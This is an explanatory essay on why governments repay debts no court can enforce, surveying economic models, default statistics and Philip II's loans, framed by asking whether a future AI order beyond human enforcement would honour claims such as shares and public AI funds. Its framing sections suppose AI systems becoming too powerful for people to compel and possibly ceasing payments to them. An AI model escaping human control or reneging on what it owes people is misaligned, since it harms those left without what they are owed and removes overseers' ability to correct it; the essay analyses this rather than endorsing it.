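# Why governments repay debts no court can enforce, and whether an AI order would honour what it owes to people

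## Why is it a puzzle that governments pay their debts, and what could an AI order owe to people?

Sovereign debt is money that a government owes. A government that spends more than it collects in taxes can borrow the difference, mostly by selling bonds, which entitle the buyer to interest on set dates and the return of the principal at the end. Banks, pension funds, insurers and private savers buy these bonds, and other governments and international bodies make loans. Tomz and Wright's *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (2013) puts public debt at about 19% of the world's financial assets in 2010. Economists have puzzled over external debt, the part that a government owes to lenders abroad.

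When a company stops paying, its lenders can go to court, and the court can seize and sell the company's property. This mostly fails against a government. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, one state's courts do not judge another state, and for centuries this kept most creditors from suing. The doctrine has since weakened, and governments now routinely sell bonds under foreign law, usually that of New York or London. *Sovereign Debt in the 21st Century* (Mitchener and Trebesch, 2021) describes a rise in creditor lawsuits in both cities. But a creditor who wins in court gets money only by finding something to seize, and a government keeps nearly all its property at home, behind its own police and army. A government also cannot easily offer property as security for a loan, as a household does with a mortgage. *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* (Bolton, Gulati and Panizza, 2022) points out that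 a pledge of property inside the borrower's own borders is not credible.

Governments also have political reasons to please their own citizens and no obvious ones to please foreign bondholders, yet most of them repay their debts most of the time.

A government's ability to pay has no clear limit, which makes it hard to explain repayment by saying that governments pay whenever they can and default only when the money runs out. Insolvency works roughly that way for a company, but a government can nearly always raise a tax, cut a pension or sell a port, and it usually becomes unwilling to impose the hardship before it runs out of such options. A finance minister who has enough dollars for either the bondholders or next month's fuel imports, and buys the fuel, has in one sense chosen to default. Lenders distinguish an excusable default, caused by bad luck they knew might occur, from a strategic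 default by a debtor that could have paid, but the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

Most economic theories of government debt assume that repayment depends on a government's willingness to pay. Bolton and colleagues question this approach because several facts about how governments borrow and how markets price their debt fit it poorly. Still, governments under heavy strain often pay. Mitchener and Trebesch find that only about 20% of episodes of severe debt distress in the two decades before their survey ended in default. Mexico in 1994–95 and Turkey in 2001 serviced their debts in full while their bond yields soared. But large loans from abroad helped Mexico pay, so its case is weaker evidence of willingness than it looks.

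### What counts as a default, and how common it is

A borrower defaults when it breaks the agreed terms of a debt by paying late, only in part or not at all. Lawyers can date a default from the breach of contract. Rating agencies also count cases in which a government pushes its creditors into accepting worse terms before it has missed a payment, and Tomz and Wright prefer this broader definition. Under the narrower legal definition, Greece had not defaulted in 2012 when it carried out the largest debt exchange in history, covering more than €200 billion of privately held debt.

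In a repudiation, the debtor goes further and declares that it does not recognise the debt at all, as Russia's revolutionary government did with the tsar's loans. Far more often, a default ends in a restructuring, in which creditors swap their old claims for new ones on terms easier for the debtor. The haircut is the share of the debt's value that creditors lose in the swap. It can be large even if the new bond has the same face value as the old one. Suppose a government owes 100 today and persuades its lenders to wait ten years without interest. At a discount rate of 5% a year, 100 in ten years is worth about 61 now, so the haircut is about 39%.

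Tomz and Wright studied 176 sovereign borrowers from 1820 onwards and found 248 external defaults by 107 of them. In any given year, a government with external debt had a 1.7% chance of defaulting on its commercial creditors. That average includes rich countries that have never defaulted and decades when hardly anyone lent across borders. Among countries that have defaulted at least once, the rate for 1980–2012 was 3.8%.

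Governments rarely default, but their defaults tend to last for years. The median default lasted 6.5 years, and a few that dragged on for decades raised the mean to 9.9. Debtors spent 18% of the time in default, and Ecuador and Honduras have each spent more than 120 years in default. Tomz and Wright think the 18% figure is more reliable than the yearly default rate, which depends on where one default ends and the next begins. They count Mexico's troubles in the 1980s as one default, while another team counts 23.

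The estimates that Tomz and Wright collected put creditors' average loss, or haircut, between 37% and 40%. Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign Haircuts*, measured 327 restructurings with private foreign creditors between 1815 and 2023 and found an average of around 45%, which was stable across the two centuries. The median for a single restructuring was 38%, close to the older estimates. About half of the restructurings postponed payment without reducing the face value. Creditors lost everything in about 3% of defaults, and those cases coincided with wars, revolutions or the break-up of states.

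So the puzzle is why governments usually pay, and why those that stop nearly always come back and settle for something over half of what they owe, even though nobody could have forced them to pay that either.

### The repayment condition

The bare logic fits in one line. A debtor whom nobody can force will pay only if default would cost it more than the payment it would save. Suppose a government must pay D today, and that if it refuses it will lose an amount L every year for ever, starting next year. Let β be its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next year's gains and losses against this year's. Next year's loss then counts as βL today, the loss of the year after as β²L, and so on. The whole series adds up to βL/(1−β), so the government pays only if

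D ≤ βL/(1−β).

If β = 0.95 and L = 2, with both L and D in percent of a year's national income, the limit is 0.95 × 2 / 0.05 = 38. This government will repay a debt of 30 but default on a debt of 50.

The limit falls from 38 to 18 if the government is less patient, with β = 0.90 instead of 0.95. It falls to about 11 if β stays at 0.95 but the loss of 2 a year ends after seven years. However, a government may keep paying a total debt larger than the limit, because D is only the payment that default would save, and the record of haircuts suggests that this is usually well short of the whole debt. A government that expects to escape only 40% of a debt of 95 would save 38 by defaulting, so the original penalty would be enough to keep it paying debts up to that size.

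If L is zero, the limit is zero however patient the debtor is, because even a debtor who cares a great deal about the future has no future loss to consider.

Economists use a fuller version of this, which goes back to a 1981 paper by Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz. In Tomz and Wright's version, a government's income varies from year to year. Each year the government compares the value of repaying, which keeps its access to loans, with the value of defaulting, which shuts it out of the market for a while and costs it a share of output. Lenders anticipate this choice. If they think the chance of default next year is π, and they could earn a safe rate r elsewhere, they pay (1−π)/(1+r) today for a promise of 1 next year. The price falls as π rises, and a government certain to default can raise nothing. This is why Bolton and colleagues say that the cost of default determines how much a country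 can borrow.

It also means that the argument over why governments pay is about what L consists of. The candidates are lost credit, force and lawsuits, lost trade, damaged trust in other dealings, and harm to the government's own citizens when they hold the debt.

### What people could hold against an AI order

The same condition could apply to a debtor that isn't a government. Suppose one or more AI systems became so powerful that people could no longer force them to pay. People might still have claims on this dominant AI order, meaning rights to receive income or resources from AI systems or from the economy they run. Some of these human claims already exist, and companies and politicians spent much of 2026 proposing others.

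The most obvious claims are the shares, bonds and pensions that people own now. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its share structure shows how far a claim on profits can already be separated from control. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, while a single share owned by the founders' company carries 50.1%. That vote fills three of the seven board seats, and a separate trust fills the other four. Google, Nvidia and other large investors hold a class of stock with the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. For now, courts can enforce these owners' claims.

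Shares and bonds would also fail in different ways. A bond specifies a sum and a date, so everyone can see a default, although a debtor that controls the currency can pay in full with money that inflation has made less valuable. A share entitles its holder to whatever dividend the board declares. An AI order could leave every share register intact but never declare a dividend, and shareholders could not identify a date on which it defaulted.

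Public equity stakes would spread ownership to people who hold no shares. The most far-reaching proposal is one that US senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders calls for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, the government would vote them and take seats on each board, and the returns would go first to direct payments and later to services such as health care and housing. The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at about $7 trillion at current valuations and the first payments, from a 5% annual dividend, at a little over $1,000 a person. That dividend would cover such payments for some 340 million people, but the valuations are less certain, because a law that took half of each company could change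 what investors would pay for the rest.

In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a milder version: a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and could pass the returns directly to citizens. By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company hand over 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

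A company can also pledge part of a windfall profit it may never make. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the fund would receive, at the board's discretion, another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline still to be announced. The fund could give to charities or pay money directly to "specific populations", which Anthropic did not name. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press, in a story Boston 25 News ran as *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, that the announcement was more an intention to act in future than an act now. That seems right, because a creditor needs to know who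 is owed how much and when, and the pledge doesn't specify any of these.

In all of these, the debtor is a company or a public fund. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, it would be the AI itself. The post argues that AI systems able to do human work should have the right to own property and make contracts, because they would then work and innovate more. People would receive their share through taxes on the wealth that AIs accumulate, and AI companies might receive a share of what their AIs earn. The post assumes that the legal system could still collect what AIs owe.

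### How far the comparison with sovereign debt holds

Timing matters in the same way in both cases. A foreign lender has the most power just before it hands over the money, when it can still refuse or set terms. By the time payment is due, the lender has only a document to show for the money it gave the borrower. People are now in something like the lender's early position, since legislatures can tax AI companies and investors can decline to fund them. Most of what the proposals promise would come later, and the largest payments would come if AI grew enormously valuable. AI could become that valuable without people losing the power to enforce their claims, but the two could easily happen together.

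The comparison with government debt is weaker for the many human claims that are entitlements rather than loans. A citizen who receives a dividend from a public fund has lent nothing and has no next loan to refuse. Sanders argues that the public is owed a return because companies trained AI on everyone's accumulated writing and knowledge. Even if he is right, people cannot withhold material the companies already have.

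Lenders refuse to lend more than they expect a government to repay, which limits its debts without anyone having to design a safeguard. The record of defaults therefore describes debts that somebody once thought were good. Entitlements have no such limit. A legislature can promise every citizen an income from AI whether or not the eventual payer would lose anything by stopping, so people could come to hold very large claims on a debtor for which L is zero.

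The creditors differ too. A government's foreign lenders are usually rich and fairly well organised. They hire good lawyers, their contracts often let a large majority of bondholders accept a settlement that binds the rest, and a few institutions may have enough at stake to spend years pursuing one debtor. A $1,000 dividend would be owed to hundreds of millions of people, each with little reason to fight alone, and many might have lost the wages they would need to afford it. Unlike foreign bondholders, they would have a vote, which would protect them as long as elections decided who controlled the payments.

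## Does a government pay because it will want to borrow again?

The simplest candidate for L, the yearly loss from a default, is lost credit. A government that refuses to pay today may find no lenders in a later year when it badly needs money.

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, set out the standard version of this argument. A country that lives off one crop, for example, gains by borrowing after a bad harvest and repaying after a good one, because an extra meal is worth more in a hungry year than in a plentiful one. If it refuses to repay, lenders cut it off, and Eaton and Gersovitz assume at first that the cutoff is permanent. When payment falls due in a good year, the government therefore weighs the money it would keep now against every future bad harvest it would face without a loan.

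### How the threat sets a debt ceiling

Suppose the country's income alternates between 110 in good years and 90 in bad ones, and lenders charge 10% interest. The government borrows b in each bad year and repays 1.1b in the next good year. Write u(c) for the benefit the country gets from consuming c. If it defaults in a good year, it consumes 110 instead of 110 − 1.1b, but next year it consumes only 90 instead of 90 + b. The same trade comes round every two years, so a government that gains from repaying over one cycle gains from it for ever. It pays if

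β[u(90 + b) − u(90)] ≥ u(110) − u(110 − 1.1b).

The left side is the benefit of next year's loan, weighted by the discount factor β, and the right side is the loss from this year's payment. Let β be 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so that the government discounts the future at the same rate as its lenders. Let u(c) be −1/c, a common utility function in which each extra unit of consumption matters less than the one before. The two sides are then equal when b is exactly 10. Lenders who know this will lend 10 in a bad year and no more, because a government that owed more would do better to default.

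This ceiling depends heavily on how uneven the country's income is. If income alternates between 120 and 80, the ceiling rises to about 29. If it alternates between 105 and 95, the ceiling is less than 0.5, although the country would like to borrow nearly 5. A country whose income varies more can borrow more because it has more to lose from a boycott. In the extreme case, Eaton and Gersovitz say, lenders could safely lend almost any amount to a country whose bad years would otherwise bring mass starvation.

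A country's debt is either the amount it wants to borrow or the amount lenders will risk, whichever is smaller. Eaton and Gersovitz, who studied the 1970 and 1974 debts of 45 developing countries, therefore had to estimate how likely each country was to be at its lenders' limit. Banks set explicit limits for each country, and Morgan Guaranty, a New York bank, had them by the late 1960s.

No government defaults in this version of the model, because lenders never lend above the ceiling. Defaults occur once harvests become unpredictable, because a government may then have to repay after a second bad harvest in a row, when it most needs the money at home. More variable income makes future credit more valuable but also makes such bad runs more likely, so Eaton and Gersovitz conclude that the ceiling could rise or fall.

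The threat also fails against a government that doesn't expect to need loans again. Such a government will borrow for as long as new loans exceed its payments, then repudiate its debts. Eaton and Gersovitz think fast-growing countries may be less reliable debtors because they will be richer later and may never borrow again. Lenders can't solve the problem by charging past defaulters more, because a government that doesn't intend to repay has no reason to mind a higher interest rate.

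### What happens if lenders come back

In the modern version of the model, exclusion is temporary. In Tomz and Wright's notation, a government starts the year owing b, in economic circumstances s, and takes the better of two options:

V(b, s) = max{Vᴿ(b, s), Vᴰ(s)}.

Vᴿ is the value of repaying. A government that repays chooses its consumption c and its new debt b′ to get

Vᴿ(b, s) = max{u(c) + βE[V(b′, s′)]}, with c = y(s) + qb′ − b.

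Here y(s) is this year's income, q is the price of a promise to pay 1 next year, s′ is next year's circumstances, and E is the average over the circumstances that might arise.

Vᴰ is the value of defaulting:

Vᴰ(s) = u((1 − γ)y(s)) + βE[pV(0, s′) + (1 − p)Vᴰ(s′)].

A defaulter loses a share γ of its income and consumes the rest. This share represents all the costs of default other than lost credit, such as disrupted trade or trouble in domestic banks. At the end of each year, the defaulter has a chance p of returning to the market with its old debts wiped out. The equations are recursive because the value of today's choice depends on the value of facing the same choice next year.

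The chance of return makes a large difference. With L = 2 and β = 0.95, a permanent loss gave a repayment limit of 38% of a year's income. Suppose instead that a defaulter is certain to lose 2 next year, but that after every year of exclusion there is a 20% chance that lenders take it back. The loss in the second year then has an 80% chance of happening, the loss in the third year a 64% chance, and so on. The limit becomes

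D ≤ βL/(1 − β(1 − p)) = 1.9/0.24 ≈ 7.9.

The limit has fallen by about four-fifths, even though exclusion still lasts five years on average. Patience also matters much less. Lowering β to 0.90 more than halved the limit when exclusion was permanent, but now reduces it only from 7.9 to 6.4.

These figures are small compared with the debts governments actually carry. Tomz and Wright report that simulations of the standard model rarely produce debts above 10% of national income, even with the extra cost γ. The external debts of 72 low- and middle-income countries peaked in 1987 at around 40% of their income, measured at face value. Versions of the model with longer-lasting bonds, or in which creditors recover part of their money after a default, produce debts closer to actual levels.

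### Why a savings account can replace a loan

The models so far assume that a government without loans has to live with its uneven income. In *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) asked what happens if a defaulter can no longer borrow but can still save. They concluded that, under fairly general conditions, a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to small countries, and that such lending must depend on direct sanctions.

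The country in the earlier example, with incomes of 110 in good years and 90 in bad ones, borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 11 in each good year. It therefore consumes 99 in good years and 100 in bad ones. If in one good year it keeps the 11, it can deposit 9.09 in a foreign bank at 10% interest, spend the rest, and draw out 10 the next year. It can repeat this forever, consuming 100.91 in good years and 100 in bad ones. The extra 1.91 every second year, discounted at 10% a year, adds up to exactly the 11 it refused to pay.

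Even without a bank, the government could set aside 10 in gold each good year and sell the gold in the bad year. It would earn no interest but would still do better than if it had paid.

| What the government does | Consumption in good years | Consumption in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Repays and keeps borrowing | 99 | 100 |
| Defaults and cannot save | 110 | 90 |
| Defaults and deposits 9.09 at 10% | 100.91 | 100 |
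| Defaults and stores 10 in gold | 100 | 100 |

Eaton and Gersovitz's threat depends on the second row. At these values the government is indifferent between the first two rows, which is why 10 was its ceiling. Once it can save, it no longer has to accept the second row.

The theorem covers far more complicated patterns of borrowing than this one, but it needs several assumptions. The country is too small to affect the world interest rate, which is positive. All its future income is worth a finite sum today, and its debt can never exceed that sum. The only penalty for default is losing access to loans, and a defaulter can still buy financial assets on ordinary market terms.

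Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2006) give a graphical version of the proof in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*. They convert the country's debt limit at each date into today's money by discounting it at the interest rate. The limit can't exceed the value of the income still to come, which approaches zero in today's money as the date gets later, so the limit must approach zero too. There must therefore be some date after which the limit, in today's money, is always lower than it was on that date.

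If the government owes the full amount on that date, it should default. From then on, it can put each payment it would have made into its own account, and withdraw each new loan it would have received from that account. The balance always equals the debt it repudiated, with interest, minus whatever it would have owed if it had kept paying. It would never again have owed as much in today's money, so the balance never falls below zero. There is always some money to spare, which the government can spend at once. It then consumes more in the year of the default than if it had kept paying, and as much in every later year.

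In the example, the government that copies the payer exactly deposits 11. A year later it has 12.10, draws 10 and leaves 2.10. By the next good year the 2.10 has grown to 2.31, and the government adds another 11 to make 13.31. The balance keeps growing because the government is saving more than it needs. A deposit of 9.09 is enough, because it grows to 10 in a year.

Lenders can follow this reasoning too, so they will refuse to let the debt reach its highest point. But the debt will also have a highest point under any lower limit they choose, and the same argument applies until the limit is zero. Lost credit therefore adds nothing to L in the repayment condition, because the debtor can replace what it loses.

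The weakest assumption is probably that a defaulter can still buy insurance, paying in advance for a contract that pays out when the harvest fails. The general proof needs this because, if harvests are unpredictable, an ordinary deposit may run out after two bad years. Hellwig and Lorenzoni list several papers in which some lending survives because such contracts are restricted, and others in which it survives because the government's preferences are inconsistent over time. A government that expects its successors to raid its savings can't count on having them in a bad year, so it has more reason to keep its access to credit.

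### Whether anyone would hold a defaulter's savings

Eaton and Gersovitz noticed that a defaulter might save instead of borrowing, but they thought creditors could confiscate what it held abroad. In late 1979 banks impounded Iranian balances and set them against Iran's debts. The government with 9.09 in a foreign bank could lose its deposit in the same way. But a creditor who takes a deposit with the help of a court or a government is using a direct sanction, which is what Bulow and Rogoff said lending depends on. The government could also avoid this risk by keeping its savings in gold at home.

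Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, raised a better objection, which doesn't depend on a court. Bulow and Rogoff assume that the government can break its promises but that the bank will keep its own. Kletzer and Wright suppose instead that nobody can commit to paying anyone. In the bad year, the bank is supposed to hand over 10. The most it can expect in return is another deposit of 9.09 a year later, which is worth 8.26 now and would have to be repaid with interest. So the bank keeps the 10, and a government that expects this won't make the deposit.

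The defaulter could look for a new lender who pays first, but Kletzer and Wright explain why a rival would refuse. Suppose the government owes its original lender 11, defaults, and borrows 10 from a rival in the next bad year. A year later it owes the rival 11. The original lender then offers to forgive the default and start lending again in return for a payment of, say, 5. The government accepts, because paying 5 instead of 11 saves it 6, and the rival gets nothing. A rival who sees this coming won't lend. Kletzer and Wright say that lenders "cheat a cheater", and they mention a parallel among the Maghribi traders, a network of medieval merchants.

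In this model, no lender has to give anything up to keep the boycott going, because the original lender makes money when it undercuts the rival. This meets a common objection to boycotts, that each lender has a reason to break them. The punishment is also temporary. The original lender withholds new loans until the government makes a payment large enough to give the lender all the gains from starting again. The lender has no reason to let the government off early, whereas a permanent break would hurt both of them and they would be tempted to call it off. Kletzer and Wright suggest that a written loan contract, though no court will enforce it, could still be useful as an announcement, from which other lenders learn who lent first and therefore that they have nothing to gain by interfering.

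However, real banks can commit themselves to future payments, because a government that deposits money in London can sue the bank there if the bank keeps it. Kletzer and Wright accept that if lenders can make such commitments, a rival lender gains by dealing with the defaulter and the original lending arrangement collapses. The court that protects the deposit might also award it to the creditors, but then repayment would depend on courts again.

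Kletzer and Wright also assume that the economy's only good cannot be stored, which rules out the gold. This matters because a government that buys gold this year and sells it next year doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, since each trade is settled on the spot. Gold is an imperfect substitute for credit because its price moves, and because a country hit by a slump soon after its default won't have had time to accumulate much. But a boycott can hurt a defaulter only to the extent that credit is better than whatever the government can store, and in the example credit is worse.

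Hellwig and Lorenzoni class Kletzer and Wright's argument, along with a 2001 paper by Mark Wright, as relying on collusion among lenders. If the world's banks agreed to refuse a defaulter's deposits as well as its requests for loans, it could not save abroad. But each bank would be turning away a customer who pays in advance. Refusing only loans would be easier for lenders, since they have an obvious reason to avoid a borrower who has just failed to pay someone else.

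### Debts that can be rolled over for ever

In their own reply, Hellwig and Lorenzoni let the defaulter save but question the interest rate. In the example, a defaulter consumed 1.91 more than a payer in each good year because the payer was paying 10% interest and the defaulter was earning it. At an interest rate of 2%, the payer would consume 99.80 in good years and the defaulter 100.20, an advantage of only 0.40. At zero interest, both would consume 100 every year, and the government would gain nothing by defaulting.

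In a growing economy, the same thing happens when the interest rate equals the growth rate. Suppose both are 3%. A government that owes 10 can borrow 10.30 next year to pay off the old debt with its interest, and the debt stays the same share of national income. It can do this for ever without handing over any resources on balance, so a default would not save it anything. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that, in their model, fear of losing future loans can support a debt limit if and only if a borrower at the limit could always repay its old debt by issuing new debt.

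Bulow and Rogoff's proof fails here because the debt grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so its present value no longer has a peak. Future income grows just as fast, so the present value of that income is infinite and puts no limit on debt.

Bulow and Rogoff take the interest rate as given, since a small country cannot change it. In Hellwig and Lorenzoni's model, the rate can get that low because everybody might default, so everybody faces a debt limit and savers have few places to put their money. The rate falls until borrowers are willing to repay. Suppose two groups of people each earn 110 in good years and 90 in bad ones, and one group has its good years when the other has its bad ones. If the economy doesn't grow, β is 0.95 and the benefit of consumption is its logarithm, their formula gives an interest rate of zero and debt limits for the two groups that add up to about 7.4. People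 consume 102.6 in good years and 97.4 in bad ones, so lending removes most of the unevenness.

Debt of this kind works rather like paper money, which people accept because they expect others to accept it later. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that the economy in their model ends up with the same consumption as one in which people save in unbacked government debt. This reliance on later lenders also makes the debt fragile. A lender who doubts that anyone will refinance the borrower next year has good reason not to lend this year, and the model always has another outcome in which nobody lends at all.

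The borrower must also be able to roll over its debt even in bad times, and governments have often failed to do so. Tomz and Wright write that the debt crises of the 1990s in Mexico, Indonesia, Korea, Thailand, Russia and Brazil were worse because so much of the debt was about to fall due. A government with a poor record also pays a spread over the safe rate, so its economy has to grow faster to keep pace with its debt. The argument probably fits rich governments whose bonds savers are eager to hold better than it fits the governments responsible for most defaults. It also cannot explain why a government makes net payments to its lenders year after year when its interest rate is well above its growth rate.

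### Lenders who don't know what kind of government they face

In all these models, lenders know what the government wants and can work out when it would default. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) drops this assumption. Its government is either a commitment type, which cannot default, or an opportunistic type, which can. Lenders can't see which type is in power, and the type changes from time to time, as it might after an election or a coup. The opportunistic type borrows exactly as the commitment type would, so lenders can identify it only when it defaults.

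Every year without a default makes lenders a little more confident that the government will repay. Suppose they start by giving each type a 50% chance, and an opportunistic government has a 20% chance of defaulting in any year. If the type didn't change, the chance that the government was the commitment type would rise to about 75% after five years of payment and about 90% after ten. The chance of a default in the following year would fall from 10% to about 5% and then about 2%, so the government could sell its bonds for more. A default would reveal at once that the government was opportunistic, and lenders would then expect a 20% chance of default each year.

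Defaults in the model come at random times, because nobody would hold the bonds the day before a default that everyone expected. Because a government's type can change, a defaulter's bad reputation fades. Amador and Phelan describe a "graduation date", a finite time after the last default at which the government's reputation stops improving. This fits the fact that some countries default repeatedly while others seem to have stopped defaulting. In the model, even an opportunistic government has a reason to pay that doesn't depend on courts.

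This model still doesn't show that governments pay simply because they will want to borrow again. Its opportunistic government keeps its debts for a while and then defaults, much as Bulow and Rogoff would predict. Lenders accept that risk because the government might be the commitment type, which always pays. But the model assumes that such governments exist and doesn't explain why. If a government pays because its constitution or its voters leave it no choice, then that constraint is the reason it pays, and future loans are a reward for having it. The economists Cole and Kehoe use reputation to explain large debts in another way. In their model, a default also damages trust outside the debt market, which adds a separate loss to L.

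### What the lenders have to control

The threat of losing credit can make a government pay only if it will later want something that only lenders acting together can supply. Loans as such don't meet this condition, because a country with good harvests ahead can save for the bad ones. Eaton and Gersovitz mention that it could also build irrigation dams, which make its income steadier without help from a bank. The threat is strongest when the government has no savings yet, or when it needs insurance against a disaster too large to save for. It weakens most when the government has grown rich or holds large reserves, and Eaton and Gersovitz observed that many heavily indebted countries did hold large reserves.

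Lenders also have to stay united, but they can do so without an agreement. They may all avoid a defaulter because they have drawn the same conclusion about it, or because they expect its first lender to undercut them. Sometimes lenders have organised themselves, as they did after Brazil and Argentina came close to default in the early 1950s, when the two countries' creditors formed clubs that set strict limits on their trade credit. Governments have found it harder to make lenders act together. When Chile announced in the early 1970s that it would reschedule its debts without its creditors' consent, the United States struggled to enforce a credit embargo against it. Yet as Chile's economy got worse, even the Soviet Union reportedly refused to help until the World Bank was lending to Chile again.

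## When do creditors forgive a missed payment?

Lenders may threaten to cut off any government that doesn't pay, but they have often been lenient when a government really was in trouble, for example after a failed harvest. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Grossman and Van Huyck, 1985; journal version 1988) starts from the observation that governments tend to default when times are visibly bad, usually withhold only part of what they owe, and can usually borrow again soon afterwards.

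Grossman and Van Huyck treat a government's debt as a contract with unwritten terms. The written terms require full payment on a fixed date, but both sides understand that the government will pay less if it has certain kinds of bad luck. A default for one of those reasons is excusable, and lenders go on lending. They stop if the government pays less than the unwritten terms require, which Grossman and Van Huyck call repudiation even if the government announces nothing.

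### A loan that works as insurance

Suppose a country's income is 105 in four years out of five and 80 in the fifth, averaging 100, and nobody knows which kind of year is coming. The government would like insurance that pays out in bad years, but its insurers would have a strong incentive to refuse once a bad year came. A loan avoids this problem because the government receives the money first.

Suppose the safe interest rate is 5%. Each year the government borrows 19.05 and puts it in safe assets, which are worth 20 a year later. It has an unwritten agreement to pay its lenders 25 after a good year and nothing after a bad one.

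| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 105 | 80 |
| Last year's loan, saved with interest | 20 | 20 |
| Payment to lenders | −25 | 0 |
| Left to consume | 100 | 100 |

The lenders lend 19.05 and receive 25 four times out of five, or 20 on average, which is a 5% return. The stated interest rate is 31.25%, because the government promises to repay 25. The extra 26.25 percentage points, which the government pays in good years, cover the defaults, so the lenders lose nothing on average by forgiving them. If there were several kinds of bad year, the payment would fall by as much as income did, and only the worst year would bring a total default.

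The government is most tempted to cheat in a good year, when it owes the most. If it refuses to pay, it can consume 125 at once, but it can never borrow again and must live on whatever it earns. It therefore pays if

u(125) − u(100) ≤ [β/(1−β)] × [u(100) − 0.8u(105) − 0.2u(80)].

The left side is the benefit of keeping the 25, and the right side is the value of having a steady 100 instead of an uncertain income in every later year. With u(c) = −1/c, the left side is 0.0020. If β is 0.95, the right side is about 0.0023, so the government pays. If β is 0.90, the right side is 0.0011, and the government would refuse. Lenders who know this will cut the loan from 19 to about 1.4, the most such an impatient government would repay.

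Grossman and Van Huyck assume that a government that repudiates its debt permanently loses its reputation. They note that letting the reputation recover would have the same effect as making the government less patient. In the example, even a 1% chance each year that lenders would trust the government again would make the full loan unsafe.

The example is also open to Bulow and Rogoff's argument about savings, because the government already owns safe assets. After refusing to pay, it could set aside 19.05 again, consume about 106 a year while the good years lasted, and still have 100 in the first bad year. It would be in trouble only after that, when its savings were gone. Grossman and Van Huyck assume that a government can save only a limited amount, and that the income figures already allow for this. Their theory is therefore better at explaining which defaults lenders should forgive than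 why a government should fear losing its lenders.

Other economists use "excusable" more strictly. *Public Debt under Excusable Default* models a government that defaults only when it could not pay even by running the largest budget surplus it can manage. The model produces a debt of 82% of national output, far more than the standard model can explain. But it gets this result by assuming that governments are never tempted to default when they can pay.

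### What a default tells lenders about the borrower

In Grossman and Van Huyck's model, lenders know what kind of government they face, so they learn nothing new from an excusable default. The political scientist Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), assumes they have to find out. He divides governments into stalwarts, which pay in good times and bad, fair-weathers, which pay only in good times, and lemons, which don't pay even when they easily could. Investors judge each borrower by its record and revise that judgment when it does something unexpected.

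Suppose lenders think a new borrower has a 40% chance of being a stalwart, 40% of being a fair-weather and 20% of being a lemon. Again, one year in five is bad. The table shows what lenders should believe after one payment falls due, if borrowers always act according to their type.

| What lenders see | Stalwart | Fair-weather | Lemon | Chance of default next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 40% | 20% | 28% |
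| Payment in a good year | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| Payment in a bad year | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default in a bad year | 0 | 67% | 33% | 47% |
| Default in a good year | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Real governments are less consistent than those in the example, but it shows that bad times only partly excuse a default. The new borrower that defaults in a bad year looks much worse afterwards, because lenders had hoped it might be a stalwart. A government already known as a fair-weather would have the same 20% chance of default before and after the bad year. Only a borrower like this can default in bad times with as little harm to its reputation as Grossman and Van Huyck's theory implies.

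A government can also improve its reputation by paying in a crisis when lenders expect it not to. This gives it a reason to endure hardship that lenders would have accepted as an excuse for missing a payment. Paying in a boom helps its reputation less, because it only shows that the government isn't the worst type of borrower, one that defaults even in good times.

The colonial bond market shows how lenders treat a borrower they are sure will pay. According to research that Tomz and Wright review, British colonies borrowed in London at rates 1 to 1.75 percentage points below those of independent countries. A colony's rate also depended less on the state of its economy, because investors expected it to pay regardless. But the empire could make its colonies pay, so they had not earned this trust as a stalwart does.

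Lenders may also learn more from what a government does before it defaults than from the default itself. Fourakis (2025) fitted a model of borrower reputation to data on how countries' credit histories affect their borrowing costs. In the model, recent defaulters have poor reputations because they ran up their debts so quickly beforehand, and the decision to default does little further damage. If so, a government can have a good excuse for missing a payment and still lose its lenders' trust, because a more responsible government would have borrowed less and would not have missed the payment.

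### Philip II and his bankers

Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, accumulated debts of nearly 60% of annual output and stopped paying his lenders four times, in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth (2008) studied 438 of his loan contracts to find out why bankers kept lending to him.

Many of the contracts had written terms that allowed for bad luck. *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* (Drelichman and Voth, 2012) describes hundreds in which the amount due or the date of payment depended on events such as the arrival of the silver fleets. If a loan fell due when the fleet arrived, the king automatically got more time when the ships were late. He could not fake a delay, because the bankers could see whether the silver had come.

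The contracts did not cover every misfortune, and Philip's four defaults came in bad times. Drelichman and Voth find that he settled quickly with his bankers and that their losses were moderate. They conclude that the defaults were more like an unwritten part of the contracts than a breakdown of lending. Philip could borrow again within a year or two.

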